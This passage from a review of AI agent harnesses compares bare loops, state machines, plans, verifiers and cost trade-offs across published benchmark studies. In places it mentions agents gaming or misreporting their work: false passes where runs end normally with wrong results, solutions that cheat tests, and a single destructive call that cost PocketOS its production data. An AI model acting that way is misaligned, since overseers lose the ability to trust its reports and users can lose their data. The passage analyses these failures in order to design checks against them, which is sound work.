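| Check | code | run the database queries for each request | Reply if all pass, otherwise Hand to person |
| Reply | model | write the closing message from the recorded results | end |

This run makes two model calls, compared with five in the bare loop. The customer's condition on order A is now a branch that the model can't skip. Code copies the card number from order B, so the refund can't go to card_22. The input to the last call is a few lines of confirmed results instead of the whole transcript.

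The remaining weak point is the form. If the model writes "scarf" where the customer wrote "jacket", the code will return the scarf and the final check will pass, unless the customer has confirmed the form first.

### From a state machine to a dependency graph

The cancellation and the return don't depend on each other, so the shop could run them at the same time. Wei's position paper generalizes this idea into a framework that treats an agent as a scheduler. The *ready set* is the set of steps whose prerequisites are complete at a given moment. In a bare loop, it contains at most one step, which the model has just chosen. In a graph, code computes the set from the dependencies and can start everything in it. Some loops also allow several tool calls in one turn, but the model decides each time whether to make more than one.

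Wei illustrates the difference with an invented request to fix a login bug and update the documentation. The bare loop searches for the login files and then the helper files, reads each in turn, and analyses them. It writes patch A, which fails the tests, and then patch B, which passes. Including the documentation update and a final report, this takes 11 turns. The graph runs the two searches in parallel, then the two reads, then both patches and the documentation update, and finishes in six rounds. It also prevents the analysis from starting before both reads finish.

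Wei's harness also limits how it recovers from a failure. It must first retry the step, then change the step's settings, and only then request a new plan, with a cap on retries. The new plan gets its own version number, so a reader of the logs can tell which plan led to which action. The harness keeps records of past failures out of the context of the steps that do the work.

The two traces involve different problems, however, because patch A fails the tests in the loop but fails to apply in the graph, before any test runs. If it had applied cleanly, the graph would have accepted it as one of the two alternatives and moved on to the tests. The tests would then have failed, and the harness would have gone through its recovery levels towards a new plan. Running both patches at once also requires two copies of the repository.

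Wei acknowledges that nobody has built the system and that the paper reports no experiments. The graph saves no time if the plan is a simple chain, and Wei roughly estimates that only 30% to 40% of agent tasks contain steps that could run in parallel.

### A restricted pipeline against a tool-using agent

Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, measured what happens when code takes over more of the work. The task was to turn questions about Java programs, such as how a user's input reaches a database call, into queries for the code-analysis tool Joern. Narasimhan compared three designs:

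1. The model writes the query directly, with help from Joern's documentation.
2. The model fills in a JSON form with fields such as the type of query, the start and end of a data flow, and the columns to return. Hand-written code turns the form into a query and runs it.
3. The model works in a ReAct loop with five analysis tools and up to ten steps, then writes an answer.

The restricted pipeline is therefore a single model call followed by ordinary code, with up to three attempts if the form is invalid. It tests giving the model a narrower job, not dividing a long task among many calls.

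With Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the expected result in 58.3% of 60 trials, the direct query in 43.3% and the agent in 25.0%. The agent used about eight times as many tokens on average. It solved six of the 20 tasks at least once, and the form solved those six and seven others. The gap between them was widest on questions about data flow, where the form scored 71.4% and the agent 19.0%. The form has fields for exactly the information needed to answer those questions.

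Several features of the test favoured the form. Narasimhan wrote both the tasks and the code that turns forms into queries, and that code covers every task in the benchmark. The agent's text answers had to match the output of a reference query, and its score rose to 35.0% under a looser rule that accepted partial overlap. The 60 trials were three repeats of 20 tasks at a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so they contain much less information than 60 separate tasks would. The result supports using a form where the possible requests are known and a program can carry them out. Because the model dates from 2024, the result gives little indication of how a current agent would do on the same questions.

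### Where a fixed structure breaks down

Some tasks have steps that nobody can list in advance. Wei's example is a request to investigate an outage and fix whatever is broken, where each finding determines the next step. Unexpected details in a request also cause trouble. The shop's form has no field for a condition on the lamp's colour, so the model must either leave the condition out, as the fixed plan did, or flag that the request doesn't fit. A harness can handle such cases by running a bare loop inside one state and keeping the states before and after it in code.

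Errors can also slip through at the hand-offs between steps. Each step receives a result without the evidence behind it, so a wrong result that looks right spreads to everything that depends on it, as when the agent in Afoud and Wu's pilot passed the wrong navigator to its next subtask. Errors in the checks also compound. By Wei's bound, the chance that ten accepted results are all correct may be as low as 60% if each check is right 95% of the time when it accepts a result and the errors are independent. Splitting a task more finely creates more places to check, but also more hand-offs where a check can fail.

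Missing links between steps are harder to find than wrong results. If an engineer forgets that the analysis needs both files, it may run with only one, and the harness will detect the error only if a check on the result fails. An unnecessary link doesn't harm the result, but it slows the run.

Finally, engineers have to maintain the structure. Wei estimates that a minimal version of the graph system would need 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple loop. If the shop starts offering refunds to gift cards, an engineer must change the form, the Return state and the database queries that check the refund. In a bare loop, the same change takes one sentence in the instructions and perhaps a new tool option, but nothing outside the model would check that the refund went where the customer asked.

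## Comparing structured agents with the bare loop

Replacing a bare loop with a planner, a verifier or a state machine adds code to maintain and usually increases the token bill. Much of the published evidence can't show whether the results improve enough to justify this, because the agents being compared differ in several ways at once.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both agents should use the same model, settings, tasks and tools. Settings alone can matter more than the harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collected public scores on SWE-bench Verified. In the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking and 74.4% with medium reasoning effort, a gap of 2.4 points. In OpenHands, a far larger harness, the same model scored 77.6%, only 0.8 points above the higher mini-SWE-agent score.

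The comparison should also give both agents the same budget. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks in one attempt, and adding a planner and a checker raises this to 75% at three times the cost. Three plain attempts would cost the same and solve about 94% of tasks, if the attempts are independent and a reliable test suite picks among them.

An experiment that adds several components at once can measure only their combined effect. Even a single component can change two things, since a written plan gives the model information and also lengthens its prompt. The runs also need repeating. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, collected results for the same model and harness twice, and the average score over 18 tasks differed between the two by as much as 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

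Scores that companies publish for their own models usually fail several of these tests, because the harness is proprietary and the number of retries may be unknown. Academic papers often compare a harness with a baseline that the harness's designers had little reason to tune. The ReAct loop that scored 0% on Google queries in Profile-Then-Reason is a likely example.

### Plans against shuffled text

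Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, separated the content of a plan from its length. Five models worked on 24 retail tasks from τ²-Bench under four conditions:

- no plan
- a plan for that particular task, which a person had written in advance
- words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count and the same wrapper as the plan
- a plan that the model wrote itself before starting

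If extra text in the prompt were enough to change the agent's behaviour, the shuffled words would change the success rate as well.

The main analysis excluded one model that never succeeded without a plan and one task that required no database change, leaving 265 pairs of runs matched by model, task and repetition. Agents given real plans did 7.17 percentage points better than agents given shuffled text, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. Agents given shuffled text did 1.9 points better than agents given no plan, a difference well within the noise, so the shuffled text didn't visibly harm them.

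Most of the gain came from DeepSeek V4 Flash (13.4 points) and Qwen Turbo (13.3 points). Doubao Pro gained 4.3 points and Kimi lost 1.4. No single model's result stayed significant after correction for multiple tests, and the pooled interval includes zero without either DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen Turbo. The gain from plans was 13.0 points on complex tasks and 2.1 on simpler ones, with complexity measured by the number of actions in the reference solution.

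The plans may also have contained information that the agent would not normally have. One plan, which the paper prints in full, includes instructions to look for a larger water bottle and a brighter desk lamp, an order of preference for the lamp's power source, and a warning that the customer may revise the request. In τ²-Bench, an agent has to learn such things from the customer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of everything the plans' author knew, so some of the 7 points may come from knowing the request in advance.

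The plans that models wrote for themselves are closer to what a deployed planner would produce. Compared with shuffled text, these plans raised Qwen Turbo's success by 17.0 points, but their effect on the other three models ranged from a loss of 7.2 points to a gain of 3.0.

### A verifier that reads the last eight messages

A second experiment, with six models and 16 retail tasks, tested a simple judge. After each run, the model that had done the task read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether the task was complete. It couldn't see the database, and a rejection didn't lead to another attempt.

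| Result of the run | Rejected | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 83 | 54 | 137 |
| Correct | 16 | 76 | 92 |

The judge caught 61% of the wrong results and withheld 17% of the correct ones, for less than one cent per run. *False passes*, runs that ended normally with a wrong result that no check flagged, fell from 57.2% to 21.0% of runs. Of the 130 runs that the judge let through, 58% were correct, compared with 40% of all runs. In a smaller airline test, it rejected 25 of 41 wrong results but also 7 of 17 correct ones.

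These figures look better than Advani's results for model judges, and pooling the six models may be part of the reason. False passes fell by 56 to 100 points for three models that almost never succeeded, but a judge that rejected everything from such models would almost always be right. For the two DeepSeek models, which solved about two thirds of the tasks, false passes fell by only 6 to 10 points, and both intervals included zero.

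### When a plan is worth more than a verifier

A plan mostly raises the number of successes and a verifier mostly lowers the number of false passes, so a developer needs a way to weigh them against each other. Zhang and colleagues value an addition to the bare loop as

*NV* = *V* Δ*P* + *L* Δ*F* − Δ*C*.

Here *V* is the value of a successful run, *L* the loss from a false pass, Δ*P* the increase in the success rate, Δ*F* the decrease in the false-pass rate, and Δ*C* the added model cost per run. They measured the last three on tasks that change the shop's records, averaging over six models:

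| Added to the bare loop | Change in success (points) | False passes avoided (points) | Extra cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written plan | +19.0 | 16.8 | $0.004 |
| Verifier at the end | +6.6 | 48.4 | $0.008 |
| Shuffled text | +5.8 | 4.3 | $0.004 |
| Rules on tool use and order | +7.0 | 4.5 | $0.005 |
| Evaluator with repairs | +4.3 | 6.4 | $0.043 |
| Plan, verifier, repairs, memory and tool rules | −4.1 | 49.8 | $0.095 |

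The verifier can't have raised the success rate, because it ran after the benchmark had scored each run, and shuffled words have no obvious way of raising it. Both rows still show gains of about six points, so the similar gains from tool rules and repairs may also be noise. The full set of components cost about 12 times as much as the verifier alone, avoided almost the same number of false passes, and did not keep the plan's gain in success rate.

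Suppose a completed request is worth $5 to the shop. For a minor request, such as a change of delivery address, a false pass might cost $2. The plan is worth 5 × 0.190 + 2 × 0.168 − 0.004 = $1.28 per run. The verifier is worth 2 × 0.484 − 0.008 = $0.96 if we count its accidental gain in success as zero. If a false pass costs $200, the plan is worth about $34 per run and the verifier about $97. Setting the two expressions equal gives *L* ≈ 0.6*V*, so with these measurements the verifier is worth more once a false pass costs more than about 60% of the value of a success.

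The formula leaves out the cost of handling rejections. The verifier rejected 99 of 229 runs, or 43%. If a person spends $3 worth of time reviewing each rejection, that adds an average of $1.30 per run. The verifier then loses 34 cents per run on the minor requests, and its value on the expensive ones barely changes.

It also assumes that a rejection prevents the loss. This verifier runs only after the refund, so it could stop a false closing message but not recover the money, and the full $200 shouldn't be counted as savings.

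### The case for the bare loop

Mini-SWE-agent has a single shell tool and leaves almost every decision to the model. It still scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort. With later models, it scored 82.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 82.6% (GPT-5.5).

Harnesses also seem to matter less with later models. The table uses scores that Guo and colleagues collected. The last column shows the share of the weakest harness's failures that the best harness avoided.

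| Model | Harnesses compared | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap (points) | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 49.0% | 53.6% | 4.6 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

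The row for Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves out a score of 33.6% from June 2024, which predates the October version of the model. Including it would widen the gap to 20 points, but part of that gap would come from the model upgrade.

The gap in points shrinks from 15.6 to 2.0, but the share of failures avoided doesn't fall steadily. A good harness avoided about a fifth of the failures with GPT-4o and nearly as large a share with Opus 4.5. Higher scores leave fewer failures to prevent, so a harness can avoid the same share of them and gain fewer points. The scores come from different sources with different settings, and the number of harnesses varies, so small differences between rows mean little.

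Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, provide a more direct comparison. They wrote 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do, such as spotting fabricated data in a manuscript, and tested models in three harnesses. Three of the models ran in all three. With MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of them, the harnesses scored about the same. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Hermes led with 61.4%. With Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, the simplest harness did best:

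| Harness | MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.8% | 68.3% | 11.5 |
| Hermes | 58.1% | 64.6% | 6.5 |
| Claude Code | 56.1% | 62.2% | 6.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that an elaborate harness can hold back a strong model. Mini-SWE-agent beat Claude Code with all four models that ran in both. However, its 6.1-point lead with Opus 4.7 is only five of the 82 tasks, and two independent runs of the same agent would often differ by that much. Nearly all the tasks took less than ten minutes, so they don't test how well the harnesses handle long runs. On the manuscript task, only Claude Code with Opus 4.7 detected that all the results in the data ended in the same digits.

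METR reported in early 2026 that commercial products didn't clearly beat its own plainer harnesses. The products were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

An even cruder method became popular in 2025, when the developer Geoffrey Huntley described a loop he named Ralph. A one-line shell script repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent. In each run, the agent starts with an empty context, uses the files and version history to find out what remains to be done, does some of it and exits. The developer stops the loop when the tests pass or the result looks good enough. Developers have reported building large programs this way, but their accounts have no control group.

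### The structure that a bare loop borrows

These results are strong evidence that a coding agent doesn't need much code around the model. But a coding agent's environment already provides checks that the shop's agent lacks. The compiler rejects malformed programs, the shell reports failed commands, a test suite measures the result independently of the model, and version control can undo a bad edit.

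Restart loops borrow even more from structured designs. Each restart gives the model a fresh context, while files keep a record of finished work. If the script runs the tests itself and stops only when they pass, the model can't skip them. Like any form of retrying, however, the loop will eventually accept whatever passes the tests, which may include a solution that cheats.

Structure can also come from training. Guo and colleagues describe a trend in which developers train planning, tool use, verification and recovery into models by having them practise in interactive environments. A model that has learned to run the tests before it finishes needs less code to make it do so. Verification is still useful, but developers did the work of adding it during training, and it helps only as far as the model's habits carry over to the new task.

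A small check can help even on software tasks. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed that agents working on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting, which left the grader with an empty patch. Adding a step that inspects the patch before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

The flaws that led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 may also make the harness seem to matter less than it does. A model that has memorized a fix needs little help from its harness, and a better harness doesn't help when a test rejects correct work. Both problems narrow the score differences between harnesses.

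### Differences between harnesses on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a different picture. Guo and colleagues looked at the public leaderboard, where the same model often appears in several harnesses:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 |
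| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 |

The gap is no smaller for the later models in this comparison. Among the 20 models tested with at least three harnesses, the median gap was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored lowest in their own developer's product.

With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness scored 13.5 points higher than Terminus 2, but its median run read 755,000 input tokens, about nine and a half times the 79,400 in the median Terminus 2 run. It also ran out of time in 7.9% of runs, compared with 18.2% for Terminus 2. Some of the score gap could therefore come from doing more work per task, which a simpler agent might also do with a larger budget.

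Leaderboards also exaggerate the gap, because it is measured between the luckiest or best-tuned entry and the worst. Anyone can tune a harness to the 89 public tasks, and a designer who tries many versions will probably submit the one that scored highest.

Experiments that run every harness with every model avoid some of these problems. Wang and Huang describe one such study from 2026, which combined six open-source harnesses with three lightweight coding models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness shifted a single model's success rate by up to 44 points, and the best harness for one model wasn't always the best for another. Token use per solved task varied more than 20-fold.

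### Very small models

The effect of the harness is easiest to see with models small enough for a consumer graphics card. Wang and Huang ran five harnesses with four models on 18 tasks that each required the agent to produce files. Code inspected the files and gave partial credit. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
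|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Mingbird is their own harness, written for small models and developed on tasks from the same families, which explains part of its lead. But the other four harnesses also differ widely from one another. Mini-SWE-agent did worst at three of the four model sizes because it requires a shell command in a fixed format in every reply, and the small models kept getting the format wrong until the harness ended the run. A harness that works well with Opus 4.7 can be nearly useless with a model that can't follow its conventions.

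Mingbird's designers expected its main advantage to come from six checks that run when the model claims to have finished. Switching all six off lowered the average score by 0.08 with the smallest model and 0.12 with the next, and barely changed it with the other two. The intervals for all four models included zero. A much simpler rule, which blocks a tool call after the model has repeated it several times in a row, seemed to matter more. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41. On eight of the 18 tasks, that model produced files only with the rule on, and there was no task where it produced files only with the rule off. Each version ran once per task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

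In one run with pi, a minimal harness with four tools, the smallest model got stuck in such a loop after it tried to list a directory using a path that didn't work in the Windows shell. It made 274 directory-listing calls, 273 of them identical, and the error messages filled its context window. On the same task, Mingbird disabled the repeated call and cleared part of the context, and the model finished. Afoud and Wu suspected that a similar guard explained much of the gain in their pilot.

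The harness's exit status did not reliably show whether a run had succeeded. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 had a normal exit status.

### A planning stage that helped and a self-critique that barely did

Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, came closer to changing one component at a time. In their tasks, an agent must turn raw files, such as stock-market or weather records, into data ready for analysis. The files contain traps like mixed units or missing periods, and the agent earns credit for producing correct data and for warning the user about them.

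One structured design wraps a tool-using loop in a four-stage cycle. First, a model call lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. The original loop then works with this outline in its prompt, but may override it. Another model call reviews the submitted answer, together with the result of a format check in code. If the answer fails the review, the loop runs again with corrections, or the harness flags the task for a person.

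Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 on average in the plain loop and 0.90 in the full cycle, and the share of traps it warned about rose from 0.74 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman read the transcripts to divide up the gain in score:

| Source | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Planning stage | +0.103 |
| More tolerant reading of the submitted answer | +0.087 |
| Review and retry | +0.011 |
| Tasks where the cycle did worse | −0.019 |

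The second row reflects a formatting problem, not a reasoning problem. In 15% of its runs in the plain loop, Haiku submitted an otherwise acceptable answer inside one extra layer of formatting, and the harness scored the answer as invalid. More tolerant parsing code would be enough to fix this. The exact contribution of the formatting fix is uncertain, because the researchers could rescore only about 30% of those failures. By their bounds, the plain loop would score between 0.74 and 0.84 with the fix, so the rest of the cycle added between 0.06 and 0.16.

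The review stage read only the submitted answer and a format check, and it ran no tests on the data, so it mostly judged what the agent had written. The plan came before the work and may have helped simply by getting the model to consider problems in the data. That is a more efficient use of an extra model call than asking whether the finished work looks right.

The cycle used 1.36 times as many tokens as the plain loop. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, scored 0.82 in the plain loop and cost about four times as much as Haiku with the cycle. Sonnet still passed more tasks outright, 67% against Haiku's 62%, so which setup is better depends on how much partial credit is worth. The cycle did not help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave up early in the plain loop and lost direction when it had a plan, while GPT-4o mini filled its context window before it could submit a clean answer.

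### Whether structure matters less as models improve

Several results suggest that structure helps stronger models less. CGAP helped GPT-5 mini less than it helped weaker models, and the verifier that read the last eight messages did little for the two strongest models in its test. Wang and Huang also describe a 2026 comparison of ten models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, in which the harness mattered less for stronger models on bug fixes.

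The same comparison found the opposite on open-ended work in code repositories. Another study they describe tested three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The researchers had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the harness, but on the harder questions the most capable model gained the most from the harness. Soteria's largest gain came with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested with it, although a run in that evaluation counted as a success only if it also followed every rule.

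Wang and Huang's results can't settle the matter. Mingbird's lead over pi shrank from 0.48 with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest, mainly because pi improved so much. If the model from a different family is left out, Mingbird's lead over goose stopped shrinking after the second model. The spread across the five harnesses didn't shrink, partly because mini-SWE-agent stayed near zero. With the largest model, Mingbird and goose both had perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks, so those tasks could no longer show a difference between them.

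The benefit of structure probably does not rise or fall steadily with model strength. A model can be too weak to follow a plan, as Flash-Lite was, or strong enough to write one without being asked. A supplied plan helps the models in between. That range depends on the difficulty of the task, so a model that needs no help with a short bug fix may need it for a week of work on the same repository. Most tests of whether structure helps use short tasks, on which strong models have the least room to improve.

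Structure can also change what an agent costs to run, or whether anybody learns that a run has failed, without changing the success rate. Wang and Huang cite an analysis of Claude Code and Codex in which accuracy depended mostly on the model, while differences in the harness changed the cost by a factor of up to 2.6. The cheap verifier in the retail experiment couldn't raise the success rate, but it cut false passes by well over half.

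Success rates barely measure safety. Benchmarks usually run agents in disposable containers or on copies of a database, so an agent that deletes everything fails only that task, and the next one starts clean. In that setting, a rule that blocks destructive calls can only lower the score, by blocking a harmless call. The safety and recovery code in the production harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied therefore adds almost nothing to a leaderboard score. PocketOS lost access to its production data through a single call, a risk that an average over benchmark tasks would not have shown.
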